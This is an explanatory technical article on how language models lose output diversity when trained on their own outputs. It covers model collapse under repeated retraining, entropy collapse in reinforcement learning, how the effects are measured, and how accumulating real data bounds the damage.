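# Diversity loss and entropy collapse in models trained on their own outputs

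## What does it mean for a model to train on its own outputs, and how is its diversity measured?

A growing share of the text that language models train on was written by language models. Some of it is web writing that a chatbot drafted. Some consists of worked solutions that one model wrote for another to imitate, and some consists of the model's own attempts at a problem, which a program scores before the model trains on them.

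Developers routinely train models on their own outputs, and it works, but it can also narrow what a model writes. Rare facts and phrasings may drop out from one generation of models to the next. A model may settle on almost the same answer every time someone asks the same question, or stop finding a correct solution that it used to find once in a hundred tries. Different papers use "collapse" for each of these problems, which is confusing because they don't always occur together and no single metric detects them all.

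### A model as a spread of possible answers

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step the network computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function named softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, as *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (2026) sets out. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each depending on everything before it:

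$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. The network outputs a probability distribution over the next token, and the software usually samples from it, drawing a token at random according to the probabilities. It then appends that token to the text and runs the network again. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore diverge at any token.

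Users can tilt the draw with a setting known as temperature. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives the formula, in which each probability goes to the power $1/\tau$ before rescaling:

$$p_\tau(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{u} p(u)^{1/\tau}}$$

If three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most probable token. Lower temperatures tend to give better text but less variety, a trade-off that *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) already treated as familiar.

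Temperature doesn't change the network's weights, so it can do little to restore an option that training has nearly eliminated. At temperature 2, a token with a probability of one in a billion rises to at most about three in 100,000, and every nonsensical token that was equally unlikely rises by the same amount.

### The order of training

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces the base model. All later training is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example responses. In preference training, it learns from pairs of responses to shift probability toward the better one. In reinforcement learning, usually the last stage, the model generates its own responses and a reward determines which ones become more likely.

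Olmo 3, an openly documented model family from the Allen Institute for AI, follows this order but adds two steps at the end of pretraining, according to its developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025). Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, give the training data for the version that reasons step by step before answering. Pretraining used 6 trillion tokens. SFT used about 2.3 million reasoning traces, all written by two other models, preference training used about 200,000 pairs, and reinforcement learning used about 105,000 prompts. A separate branch skips the middle stages and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, which makes Olmo 3 unusually useful for studying what each stage does.

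Model-written text can enter at any of these points. In SFT data, it often comes from a stronger model rather than the one being trained. But for the previous generation, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes preference data that included responses sampled from the developers' own partially trained models.

### Three loops

A loop arises when a model's outputs influence the training of a later model or a later version of the same model. Three such loops are relevant here, and they differ in who or what writes the training text and selects from it.

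**Retraining on generated text.** A model writes a body of text, a new model trains on it, and the new model writes the text for its successor. In the plainest version nobody selects anything: every sampled sentence goes in with equal weight. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write the training data at round $t$ as a mixture,

$$\mathcal{D}_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,\mathcal{D}_0 + \lambda_t\, p_{\theta_t}$$

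where $\mathcal{D}_0$ is the distribution of human text, $p_{\theta_t}$ is the current model's distribution and $\lambda_t$ is the generated share. With $\lambda_t = 1$ the new model sees no human text at all. This is the loop in which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, described "model collapse".

In **reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)**, a model trains on its own complete responses, called rollouts. The model is called a policy, meaning a probability distribution over what to write next. Given a prompt, such as a mathematics problem, the policy generates a group of rollouts, and a verifier, a program that checks answers, marks each one right or wrong. An update then makes the accepted responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely. In GRPO, a common algorithm, the size of the change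 depends on each response's advantage, which is its score relative to the group's average. The updated policy then generates the next batch of rollouts.

Here the policy generates rollouts and the verifier selects among them. The verifier adds outside information about which answers are correct, but it can't reward a solution that no rollout contains.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the probabilities of another, the teacher. In **self-distillation**, both are the same network, but the student receives only the prompt, while the teacher also receives some extra context.

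*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) gives a small example. The prompt asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the model writes one that includes n. The feedback is "Don't include n." With that feedback added to the prompt, the same model recomputes the probability of each token in its original answer. Most tokens stay about as likely as before, but a few at the point of the mistake become less likely. Training then lowers the probabilities that the student, which is the model without the feedback, gives to those few tokens.

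In words, the objective is this: at every position in a response that the model wrote, make the next-token probabilities it gives *without* the extra context match those it gives *with* it. To turn that into a formula one needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p(i) \log \frac{p(i)}{q(i)}$$

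It is zero when $p$ and $q$ agree everywhere and positive otherwise. Writing $\pi_\theta$ for the policy and $f$ for the extra context, the self-distillation loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \mathrm{sg}[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})]\big)$$

The operator sg ("stop gradient") holds the teacher fixed during each update, so that the student moves toward the teacher and not the reverse.

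The order of the two distributions inside the KL matters for diversity. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the student has dropped the second one. With the student first, as above, the divergence is $\log 2$, about 0.69. With the teacher first, it is infinite. The student-first objective therefore penalizes the student only moderately for losing an option that the teacher still has. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) derives the same student-first objective but reports that the teacher-first order worked best in its experiments. Hübotter and colleagues got more stable training from a symmetric compromise between the two.

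Shenfeld and colleagues used expert demonstrations as the extra context. On a task of choosing the right software tool, the model solved 42% of the examples alone and all of them with the matching demonstration in its prompt. The demonstration moved the model's distribution only 0.68 nats from the original (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms), compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the same demonstrations. The training target is therefore close to the original model, at least for one round, which may explain why the method appeals to people who worry about damaging a model.

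The updated student can then serve as the next round's teacher. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) calls this recursive self-distillation. It also describes an "off-policy" version, in which the teacher writes the responses and its distribution comes first in the KL divergence. How much outside information enters the loop depends on the extra context. A runtime error or a human demonstration adds information about the task, but the fixed cue "Excellent", one of several the paper tested, does not.

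### Entropy, pass@k and semantic diversity

Entropy measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are. At position $t$, over a vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$, the definition in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) is the standard one:

$$\mathcal{H}_t = -\sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

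For the three tokens at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the terms are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, which add up to an entropy of 0.80 nats. The maximum for three tokens is $\log 3$, or 1.10, when all are equally likely, and the minimum is zero, when one token is certain. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the entropy to 0.35 nats, and raising it to 2 increases the entropy to 1.02.

Training logs usually show entropy averaged over many token positions, which is small because the context nearly determines most tokens in a sentence. *What Broke & Why* (2026) documents a run in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. If those figures are in nats, they are equivalent to a choice between two tokens with probabilities of roughly 95% and 5% at the start, and about 98.7% and 1.3% at the end.

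Pass@k asks a different question: if the model gets $k$ attempts at a problem, how likely is at least one of them to be correct? If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

and the score on a benchmark is the average over its problems. A problem with $p = 0.05$ looks nearly hopeless at one attempt. At ten attempts the chance is 40%, and at a hundred it is over 99%.

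Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so evaluators draw $n$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones and estimate. Plugging $c/n$ into the formula gives a biased answer, as Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, pointed out. Their estimator, now the usual one, is

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ samples picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. With ten samples, two of them correct, and $k = 5$, the estimator gives 0.78 and the naive formula gives 0.67.

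Chen and colleagues introduced Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, which solved 28.8% of their 164 programming problems in one attempt and 70.2% within a hundred attempts per problem. The best sampling temperature depended on the number of attempts, $k$. For one mid-sized model, it was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, which helps when only the best of many counts.

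At large $k$, pass@$k$ measures coverage, the range of problems that the model can solve at all. A model that always solves half the problems in a set and never solves the other half scores 50% at pass@1, and so does a model that solves every problem half the time. At pass@10, the first model still scores 50%, while the second scores 99.9%.

Semantic diversity concerns meaning. An embedding model turns each response into a vector, so that texts with similar content point in similar directions, and the measure is the average distance between pairs. The distance between two responses is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. For $K$ responses to one prompt, with vectors $u_1, \dots, u_K$, Karouzos and colleagues average it over all pairs:

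$$D = \frac{1}{K(K-1)} \sum_{a \neq b} \big(1 - \cos(u_a, u_b)\big)$$

A value near 0 means the responses are all much the same, and a value near 1 means they have little in common.

Embeddings capture topic as well as claim, so "The capital is Canberra" and "The capital is Sydney" can have similar embeddings although they contradict each other. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* avoids this problem by putting two answers in the same group only if each entails the other.

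### Where the measures part company

Four imaginary models answer the question "What is 17 × 6?" (the correct answer is 102). Their entropy is measured over complete responses, in nats.

| Model | What it writes | Entropy | Distinct answers | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | always "102" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | five phrasings of "102", equally often | 1.61 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | "102" half the time, "112" half the time | 0.69 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.999 |
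| D | always "112" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Model B has the highest entropy, but its outputs all mean the same thing. A and D both have zero entropy, although A is always right and D is always wrong. If training turned C into either of them, entropy would fall by the same amount. The change to A would be no cause for concern, but the change to D would leave the model unable to solve a problem it used to solve in a few attempts. Calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, is a separate property.

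Real models show the same gaps between measures. On creative-writing prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 in the Olmo 3 base model to 0.80 in the finished reasoning model, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Similar wording is also weak evidence of correctness, since Chen and colleagues found that Codex's wrong programs often resembled the reference solution more closely than its right ones did. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that low entropy is desirable where the model's dominant answer is already correct, and harmful on problems where correct solutions exist but are rare. That seems right, so a falling entropy curve isn't enough to determine whether a training run is going badly.

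### What "collapse" refers to

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers on model collapse by hand and found eight definitions, some of them in conflict. Under one, any rise in error from generated data counts as collapse, while another requires error to grow without limit. Others define collapse as vanishing variance or the disappearance of rare data. The definition used can change the conclusion. When Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator on generated pictures, its error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same curve as evidence that collapse had not happened, because the error had stopped growing.

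In the sections that follow, "model collapse" means the loss of rare content, and later of quality, over generations of training on generated data. "Entropy collapse" means the drop in a policy's entropy to a very low level during a reinforcement learning run, as probability concentrates on a few tokens, which *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes. Falling coverage and falling semantic diversity are named separately because either can happen without the other. "Neural collapse" is unrelated. Xie and Hu explain that it is a geometric regularity, often a helpful one, in the last layer of image classifiers and other classification networks.

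## Why do rare outputs vanish when models are retrained on generated data?

In the simplest retraining loop, only the first model trains on real data, and each later one trains only on $n$ items sampled from its predecessor. Alemohammad and colleagues call this kind of loop self-consuming in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2024). Few developers use a loop this simple, since most pipelines filter generated text before training on it, as Le notes in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026). But theorists can solve this full-replacement case exactly, and it isolates the effect of copying when no new information comes in.

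Shumailov and colleagues attribute the damage to three kinds of error that compound over the generations. The main one is finite sampling, since a sample of $n$ items can't contain everything the model might have produced. The second is limited expressiveness, which arises when no setting of the model's parameters matches the data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. The third is imperfect training, in which the training algorithm and the choice of objective keep the network from reaching the best fit it could represent. Even a perfect learner would face sampling error, which is enough on its own to eliminate rare outputs.

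### How a rare word disappears

Take the most basic language model possible, a list of words with their frequencies. Training it means counting words, and sampling from it means drawing words at random. If a word has probability $p$, then the chance that $n$ draws all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

as Riis (2026) sets out in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*. With $p = 0.001$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the word should turn up once on average, yet 37% of samples won't contain it. For a word ten times as common the figure is about 0.004%, and for one ten times as rare it is 90%. A missing word gets a count of zero, so no later model in the line can ever write it.

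Distinctive phrases tend to disappear before the words in them do, because a phrase is rarer than any word in it. Riis works with n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it and use a shorter context when the full one no longer appears in the training text. Their output stays fluent but becomes more generic.

How long does a word last? Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked this out for repeated rounds. If a word occurred $c$ times in the original data and is fairly rare, the chance that it is still present after $k$ rounds is close to

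$$1 - e^{-c\,g_k}, \qquad g_1 = 1, \quad g_{k+1} = 1 - e^{-g_k}$$

where $g_k$ always lies between $1/k$ and $3/k$. Some values:

| Occurrences in the original data | Present after 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 86% |

A word with ten times the count lasts roughly ten times as many rounds. By the same formula, a word that occurred 10,000 times has an even chance of lasting almost 30,000 rounds. Material that appeared only once or a few times disappears quickly, and natural text contains a great deal of it.

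### Neutral drift

Riis proves that a word's expected share in the next generation equals its share in the current one, however rare it is. But the actual share fluctuates at random, and a word whose share reaches zero can't come back. Rare words usually disappear first because their shares start close to zero.

Population geneticists call this neutral drift, and their standard model of it, the Wright–Fisher process, is mathematically identical to the word-counting loop. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, compares it to the way rare surnames die out by chance in small villages.

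Drift can make a rare output take over completely, with a probability equal to its initial share. Suppose a model opens 95% of its letters with "Hello" and 5% with "Good day". Retraining keeps changing these shares until one greeting reaches 100%, after which the other can't return. If many copies of this loop run in parallel, the average share of "Good day" across them stays at 5%, because no round changes the expected share. Since every copy ends at either 0% or 100%, "Good day" must take over in 5% of them.

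When a model is retrained only on its own outputs, drift leads to a single outcome. Chance determines which, so it need not be the best output or even the most common one. *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (Borkar, 2025) proves this in a very general setting that covers continuous data as well as lists of words. Any steady supply of outside data, however small, prevents this total collapse. When reinforcement learning makes a rare correct solution disappear, part of the cause is selection, because the reward pushes probability elsewhere. Unlike drift, selection changes the solution's expected share.

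The rate at which variety disappears under drift follows from a short argument. Let $H$ be the probability that two random draws from the model differ. The next model is a list of $n$ sampled items, and two draws from that list pick the same entry with probability $1/n$, in which case they can't differ. Otherwise they differ with probability $H$, as before. On average, therefore,

$$H_{t+1} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right) H_t$$

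which is the decay law that Gilestro's simulations reproduce to within 0.5%.

### The same loop with a bell curve

Numbers behave like words here. Suppose the model is a Gaussian, or bell curve, with a mean and a variance. Each generation draws $n$ numbers from it, and the next Gaussian takes their average as its mean and their average squared distance from that mean as its variance. This is the maximum-likelihood fit, the curve under which the sample is most probable. The expected variance then shrinks by the same factor:

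$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2_{t+1} \mid \sigma^2_t] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\sigma^2_t$$

Variance shrinks for the same reason. A distribution's variance is half the average squared difference between two draws from it, and two draws from a list of $n$ numbers pick the same entry with probability $1/n$, so each generation loses a fraction $1/n$ of the variance on average. With $n = 100$, about 37% of the variance is left after 100 generations, since $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$.

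The standard correction for this bias is to divide by $n-1$ instead of $n$ when averaging the squared distances, which keeps the expected variance constant across generations. Shumailov and colleagues prove that even with this correction, the variance still goes to zero with probability one.

Each refit multiplies the variance by a random factor. The factor averages 1, but the product of many such factors usually shrinks. Suppose the factor is either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability. The product of one of each is 0.75, and the product of ten of each is 0.056. The average across many lineages stays at 1 only because a few draw unusually many 1.5s and end up with an enormous variance, while nearly all the rest shrink. In the Gaussian loop with $n = 100$, a typical lineage loses about 1% of its variance per round even with the unbiased formula, and has about 36% left after 100 rounds. The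 maximum-likelihood formula also lowers the average variance, so a typical lineage has about 13% left. The 37% above is higher because it is an average, which the few high-variance lineages pull up.

The mean also moves by a random step in each round of retraining. These steps get smaller as the spread shrinks, so the mean eventually settles away from its original value, leaving the final model with a narrow distribution centered in the wrong place.

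How long this takes depends on $n$, the number of samples per round. Suresh and colleagues bound the probability that the standard deviation is still above a given level after $k$ rounds, and the bound shrinks roughly as $e^{-k/4n}$. With 100 samples per round, it guarantees a less than 5% chance that at least a tenth of the original spread remains after about 2,100 rounds. With a million samples per round, the same guarantee takes about 21 million rounds.

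These are long times, and Suresh and colleagues conclude that simple models with near-optimal fitting lose information slowly. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, go further and consider the disappearance of variance too slow to matter much in practice. That seems right for the bulk of a distribution, but the first states disappear much sooner. *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes* (2025) derives the distribution of the time until the first state disappears from only the sample size, the number of states and their starting probabilities. The paper tests this formula by repeatedly retraining a small predictor on its own predictions. The first extinction came after 310.54 rounds on average, and the spread of times followed the formula, which has no adjustable parameters.

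### The 2024 language-model experiment

Shumailov and colleagues saw damage within just nine generations. The design of their experiment, which made model collapse famous, partly explains why the damage appeared so quickly.

The first model in the experiment was OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, small even at the time, fine-tuned on a collection of Wikipedia text called wikitext2. The original text was then cut into blocks of 64 tokens, and the model continued each block for another 64. These continuations formed a dataset the same size as the original, on which the next model was fine-tuned. The process continued to generation 9, and the whole experiment was run five times with different random seeds.

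On real Wikipedia text that it had not trained on, OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real data. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token, so a perplexity of 34 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. When later generations trained on no original data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the degradation was minor.

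In one example, the generation 0 model continued a passage on medieval church towers with muddled but relevant sentences about Perpendicular Revival architecture. By generation 5 the continuation was a long list of languages, and by generation 9 it was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repeated phrases made the later models worse, roughly doubling their perplexity, so repetition as such wasn't the cause.

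The design differs from neutral drift in two ways. The continuations came from a beam search, which looks for a high-probability continuation instead of drawing one at random, so unlikely wordings entered the next training set less often than they would have under random sampling. According to Le, Alemohammad and colleagues found a similar effect in image models, where sampling biased toward quality kept individual images realistic but sped up the loss of diversity. On the other hand, the prompts were real text in every generation, so some human information kept entering the loop.

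### How closely trained models follow drift

Le removed both complications by having OPT-125m write every block without a prompt, using plain sampling at temperature 1. Over ten generations, perplexity rose from 47 to 102. The training text in generation 10 contained 59% as many rare words (those outside the 1,000 most frequent) as at the start. In Le's simulation of neutral drift, which used only the word counts, 33% remained.

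The transformer lost fewer rare words than pure drift would cause, probably because every generation started again from Meta's pretrained weights. Those weights encode rare words that have dropped out of the generated text, so each new model can bring some of them back. Le tested this on 20,700 abstracts of computational-linguistics papers, all written after OPT's pretraining, with 30% fresh text in each generation. Lineages that restarted from the pretrained weights levelled off at a moderate loss. Lineages that carried their weights forward had nearly twice the excess error on rare words, and it was still growing when the experiment stopped. But in a separate test on fictional facts that stayed fixed, carrying weights forward preserved far more knowledge than restarting did, because each generation added what it learned to what it had inherited.

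The drift calculation is much more accurate for simpler models. Le also trained trigram models, which predict a word from the two before it, on *On the Origin of Species* and *Moby-Dick*, with 30,000 tokens per generation. After twelve generations, about four in five rare words had disappeared, and perplexity on human text had grown by a factor of 7.7 for Darwin and 4.1 for Melville. A sample from the last Darwin model begins "struggle of the on that may inheritable detected i hybrids". The drift calculation was never off by more than 0.03, even though nothing in it was fitted to the results.

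A model's learning errors can also eliminate rare outputs much faster than drift, the chance loss that comes from sampling. When Le used a small transformer that generates text one character at a time, only 4% of the rare words remained after six generations. Most of that loss came in the first generation, because the model misspelled most of the rare words.

Gilestro found departures from drift in both directions. Small networks that generate sequences smoothed the distribution, spreading some probability onto items absent from their training data, and they collapsed more slowly than drift predicts. An image autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs pictures, instead concentrated on its most common outputs. Trained on its own images of handwritten digits, it went from thirty distinct modes (clusters of similar outputs) to one within fifteen generations. Gilestro treats a real learner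 as drift plus a measurable bias, which fits Le's results well.

Smoothing makes collapse harder to measure. A softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so a neural network can keep every rare item possible but with the wrong probability, and can also allow many items that never occurred in the real data. Counting the items that remain possible would therefore understate the collapse. Gilestro instead uses the KL divergence with the real distribution first, the order that penalizes lost items more heavily.

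### Early and late collapse

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish two stages. In early collapse, a model loses information about the tails of the distribution, its low-probability events. In late collapse, its output barely resembles the original data and usually varies much less. The letter-writing model that no longer writes "Good day" is in early collapse, and the model that produced the list of jackrabbits is in late collapse.

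In late collapse, output narrows and errors accumulate. Shumailov and colleagues scored each generation's text with the first model. Over the generations, the first model assigned high probability to a growing share of the text, as one would expect when the tails are lost. But a growing fringe of the text was something the first model would almost never have produced, because each generation trained on its predecessor's mistakes as if they were real data and added its own.

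Early collapse is harder to notice because common tokens make up most of any test text and so dominate average perplexity. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) argues that this average can remain stable while diversity shrinks. It proposes tracking the model's predictive entropy and the drift in its internal representations from one generation to the next, which change sooner. In Le's abstracts experiment, the lineages that restarted from pretrained weights had an excess error of 0.48 nats per rare word and 0.21 per frequent word, so a single average would have hidden more than half of the damage to rare words.

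### From new images to copies

Shi and colleagues studied a kind of narrowing that measuring variance doesn't reveal. They used diffusion models, image generators that learn to turn noise into a picture step by step. In each round, they trained a new model from scratch on only the previous model's output. The original images came from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs.

One experiment measured the distance between each generated image and the most similar image in the training set. The average distance, called the generalization score, is high when the model produces new images and near zero when it reproduces its training images. Starting from 32,768 photographs, the early models generated new images, but within several rounds of retraining, later models could only copy. The score fell almost exponentially, though more slowly for larger datasets. With 1,024 photographs,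 the model was memorizing from the first round.

Each round used the same number of images, so dataset size can't explain the change. But the entropy of the training set fell, which Shi and colleagues estimated from the distance between each image and its nearest neighbour. The generated images gathered into many tight clusters, and a network can memorize a clustered dataset more easily than a varied one of the same size. Across all dataset sizes and rounds, entropy correlated at 0.91 with the logarithm of the generalization score, while variance correlated much more weakly. The clusters remained spread over about the same region as the real photographs, so the overall variance changed little even though the space between clusters had emptied.

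The slow rates in the Gaussian case depend on the model producing new values, which a Gaussian still does after losing some variance. A model that only copies its training images behaves like the word-counting model, with each image equivalent to a word that occurred once. If it copied images uniformly at random, 37% of them would vanish in the next round and 16% would remain after ten rounds. A larger dataset would delay copying but wouldn't slow the loss once copying began, because each image would still have a count of one.

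### Predicting which rare outputs go first

Under the drift account, outputs with the fewest copies in each training set vanish first. Real learners add their own biases, so a forecast needs to combine these counts with some measurement of the learner. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) make such a forecast in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, without running the whole loop at every setting. Their loop is milder than full replacement because each round's 128 training examples include some fresh real data. The rest come from the previous model, sometimes with added noise.

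They use probability theory to calculate the exact chance, given the current model, that the next training set will contain each possible number of rare examples. To find out what a network learns from a training set with a given number of rare examples, they train many models for a single generation and record how much of the rare mode each one reproduces. Chaining these two steps over six rounds gives the probability that the final model produces the core of the rare mode, its most typical examples, less than half as often as it should.

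The forecasting method was tested on ten kinds of generative model with two-dimensional toy data, and the forecasts were fixed before the real loops were run. For nine of the ten, the predicted probability of losing the core was off by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points. For the tenth, a diffusion model with a deterministic sampler (DDIM), the error was 16.4 points. Its outliers accumulated over successive rounds until they made up 47% of its output in the rare region, which could not have been detected from any single generation. A modified sampler that stopped this build-up reduced the error to 4.9 points. The method therefore depends on the model responding to similar data the same way in round six as in round one.

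Zhang and colleagues then used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with T-shirts as the common class and bags as the rare one at 20%. After six rounds with added noise, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their proper share, compared with 82% in the loop without noise. The noise had pushed some T-shirts across the classifier's boundary, where they counted as bags, and had pushed typical bags toward the edge of their class. The number of bags alone would therefore have hidden the loss of typical ones.

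## Does adding real data or selecting the best outputs stop the loss?

The loops in the previous section discard all earlier data after each round. Real training sets grow instead. Meta's Llama models went from 1.4 trillion training tokens to 2 trillion and then 15 trillion, and old web pages stay online while new ones appear beside them. Researchers therefore compare three regimes:

- **Replacement:** each model trains only on its predecessor's outputs.
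- **Accumulation:** each model trains on the original real data plus everything that all earlier models generated.
- **Fixed budget:** the data accumulates, but each model trains on a random sample of constant size from the pool.

If each round adds as much generated data as there was real data at the start, the real share of the pool falls to a half, then a third, then a quarter, and eventually to almost nothing. Accumulating data might therefore seem only to delay the damage.

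### Why keeping old data bounds the error

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, showed with linear regression why it does more than that. Take $T$ examples, each with $d$ input numbers and a label. The label is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The first model estimates the weights from these real examples. It then writes new labels for the same inputs, with fresh noise of the same size, and the next model fits those. Under replacement, the squared error of the $n$-th model (beyond the unavoidable noise) is

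$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1} \times n$$

so every round adds the same amount of damage. Under accumulation it is

$$E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1} \times \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i^2} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1} \times \frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

The $i$-th batch makes up $1/i$ of the data when it arrives, so its noise moves the fitted weights only $1/i$ as far as it would alone. The variance it adds is therefore scaled by $1/i^2$, and the sum of these factors, $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots$, stays below 1.65 however many batches are added.

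The table gives the error relative to that of the first model, when $T$ is much larger than $d$.

| Training data | After 10 models | After 100 models | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 10 | 100 | grows without limit |
| Only the latest model's outputs, in growing amounts | 2.9 | 5.2 | grows without limit |
| Accumulation | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |
| Only real data, in growing amounts | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |

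The second row controls for dataset size. Larger batches of generated data slow the damage, but the error still grows logarithmically with the number of rounds, whereas keeping the old data stops the growth.

The bell-curve loop behaves the same way. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, proved that with $n$ samples per round, accumulation leaves an expected variance of

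$$\sigma_0^2 \cdot \frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt{n})}{\pi/\sqrt{n}}$$

however long the loop runs. For $n = 100$ that is 98.4% of the original. Replacement leaves 37% after 100 rounds, and eventually nothing. With the maximum-likelihood fit, round $k$ now removes a fraction $1/(nk^2)$ of the expected variance instead of $1/n$, and the same arithmetic holds for the variety of words in the word-counting loop. A rare word can't die out there at all, because its original occurrence stays in the pool.

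Experiments with neural networks mostly support this. Gerstgrasser's team pretrained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data came from models. Under replacement, the error on held-out stories rose for every model size and sampling temperature, and it rose faster at low temperature. By round eight, a 125-million-parameter model was producing sentences such as "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant, twice would measure how much she lovedk". Under accumulation, the error stayed level or fell. A diffusion model that generates molecular shapes gave similar results over eight rounds, and its error stayed roughly constant under accumulation.

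The results were less reassuring when Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained variational autoencoders on 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. When synthetic images replaced the earlier data, every generated face ended up looking much the same. Accumulating the data slowed the decline greatly, but the error kept rising. The faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared. Keeping old data protects rare features against unlucky sampling, but it does little when a network fails to learn those features, because each such network adds more faces without glasses to the pool.

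### A fixed training budget

Training on all the accumulated data also requires a computing budget that grows with the data. If the budget doesn't grow, a developer has to sample from the pool, and after 100 rounds of equal size, only about 1% of that sample is original real data.

Kazdan and colleagues tested this regime, which they call "accumulate-subsample", in five settings: bell curves, kernel density estimates (smooth curves built from individual data points), linear regression, fine-tuning of language models, and pretraining on TinyStories. In all five, the error on real data lay between those of the other two regimes. It typically levelled off, but at a higher value than under accumulation. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, nobody had proved as of March 2025 that the error must level off.

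A plateau in average error is weak evidence that rare content survives, for the reasons given in the previous section. Schaeffer's team knew of no work connecting the regimes to any notion of collapse other than average error on real data. The variance results above partly fill that gap, but only for simple distributions.

### The opposing result

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) finds that when as little as 1% of a training set is synthetic, enlarging the set further can be useless. This seems to contradict the results above.

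Their setting is again linear regression, but with a single round of training. A share $p_2$ of the examples carries labels from a "synthetic" rule whose weights differ from the true ones by a random amount with covariance matrix $\Delta$. As the dataset grows with $p_2$ held fixed, the usual error shrinks toward zero and an extra term remains:

$$\zeta \approx p_2^2 \,\mathrm{tr}\,\Delta$$

where $\mathrm{tr}\,\Delta$, the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, measures the total size of the mismatch. The reason is simple. With unlimited data, the fitted weights settle at a blend of the two rules, a fraction $p_2$ of the way from the true weights to the synthetic ones. More data of the same mixture only pins down that blend more precisely. The term vanishes if the synthetic data is perfect or if its share goes to zero.

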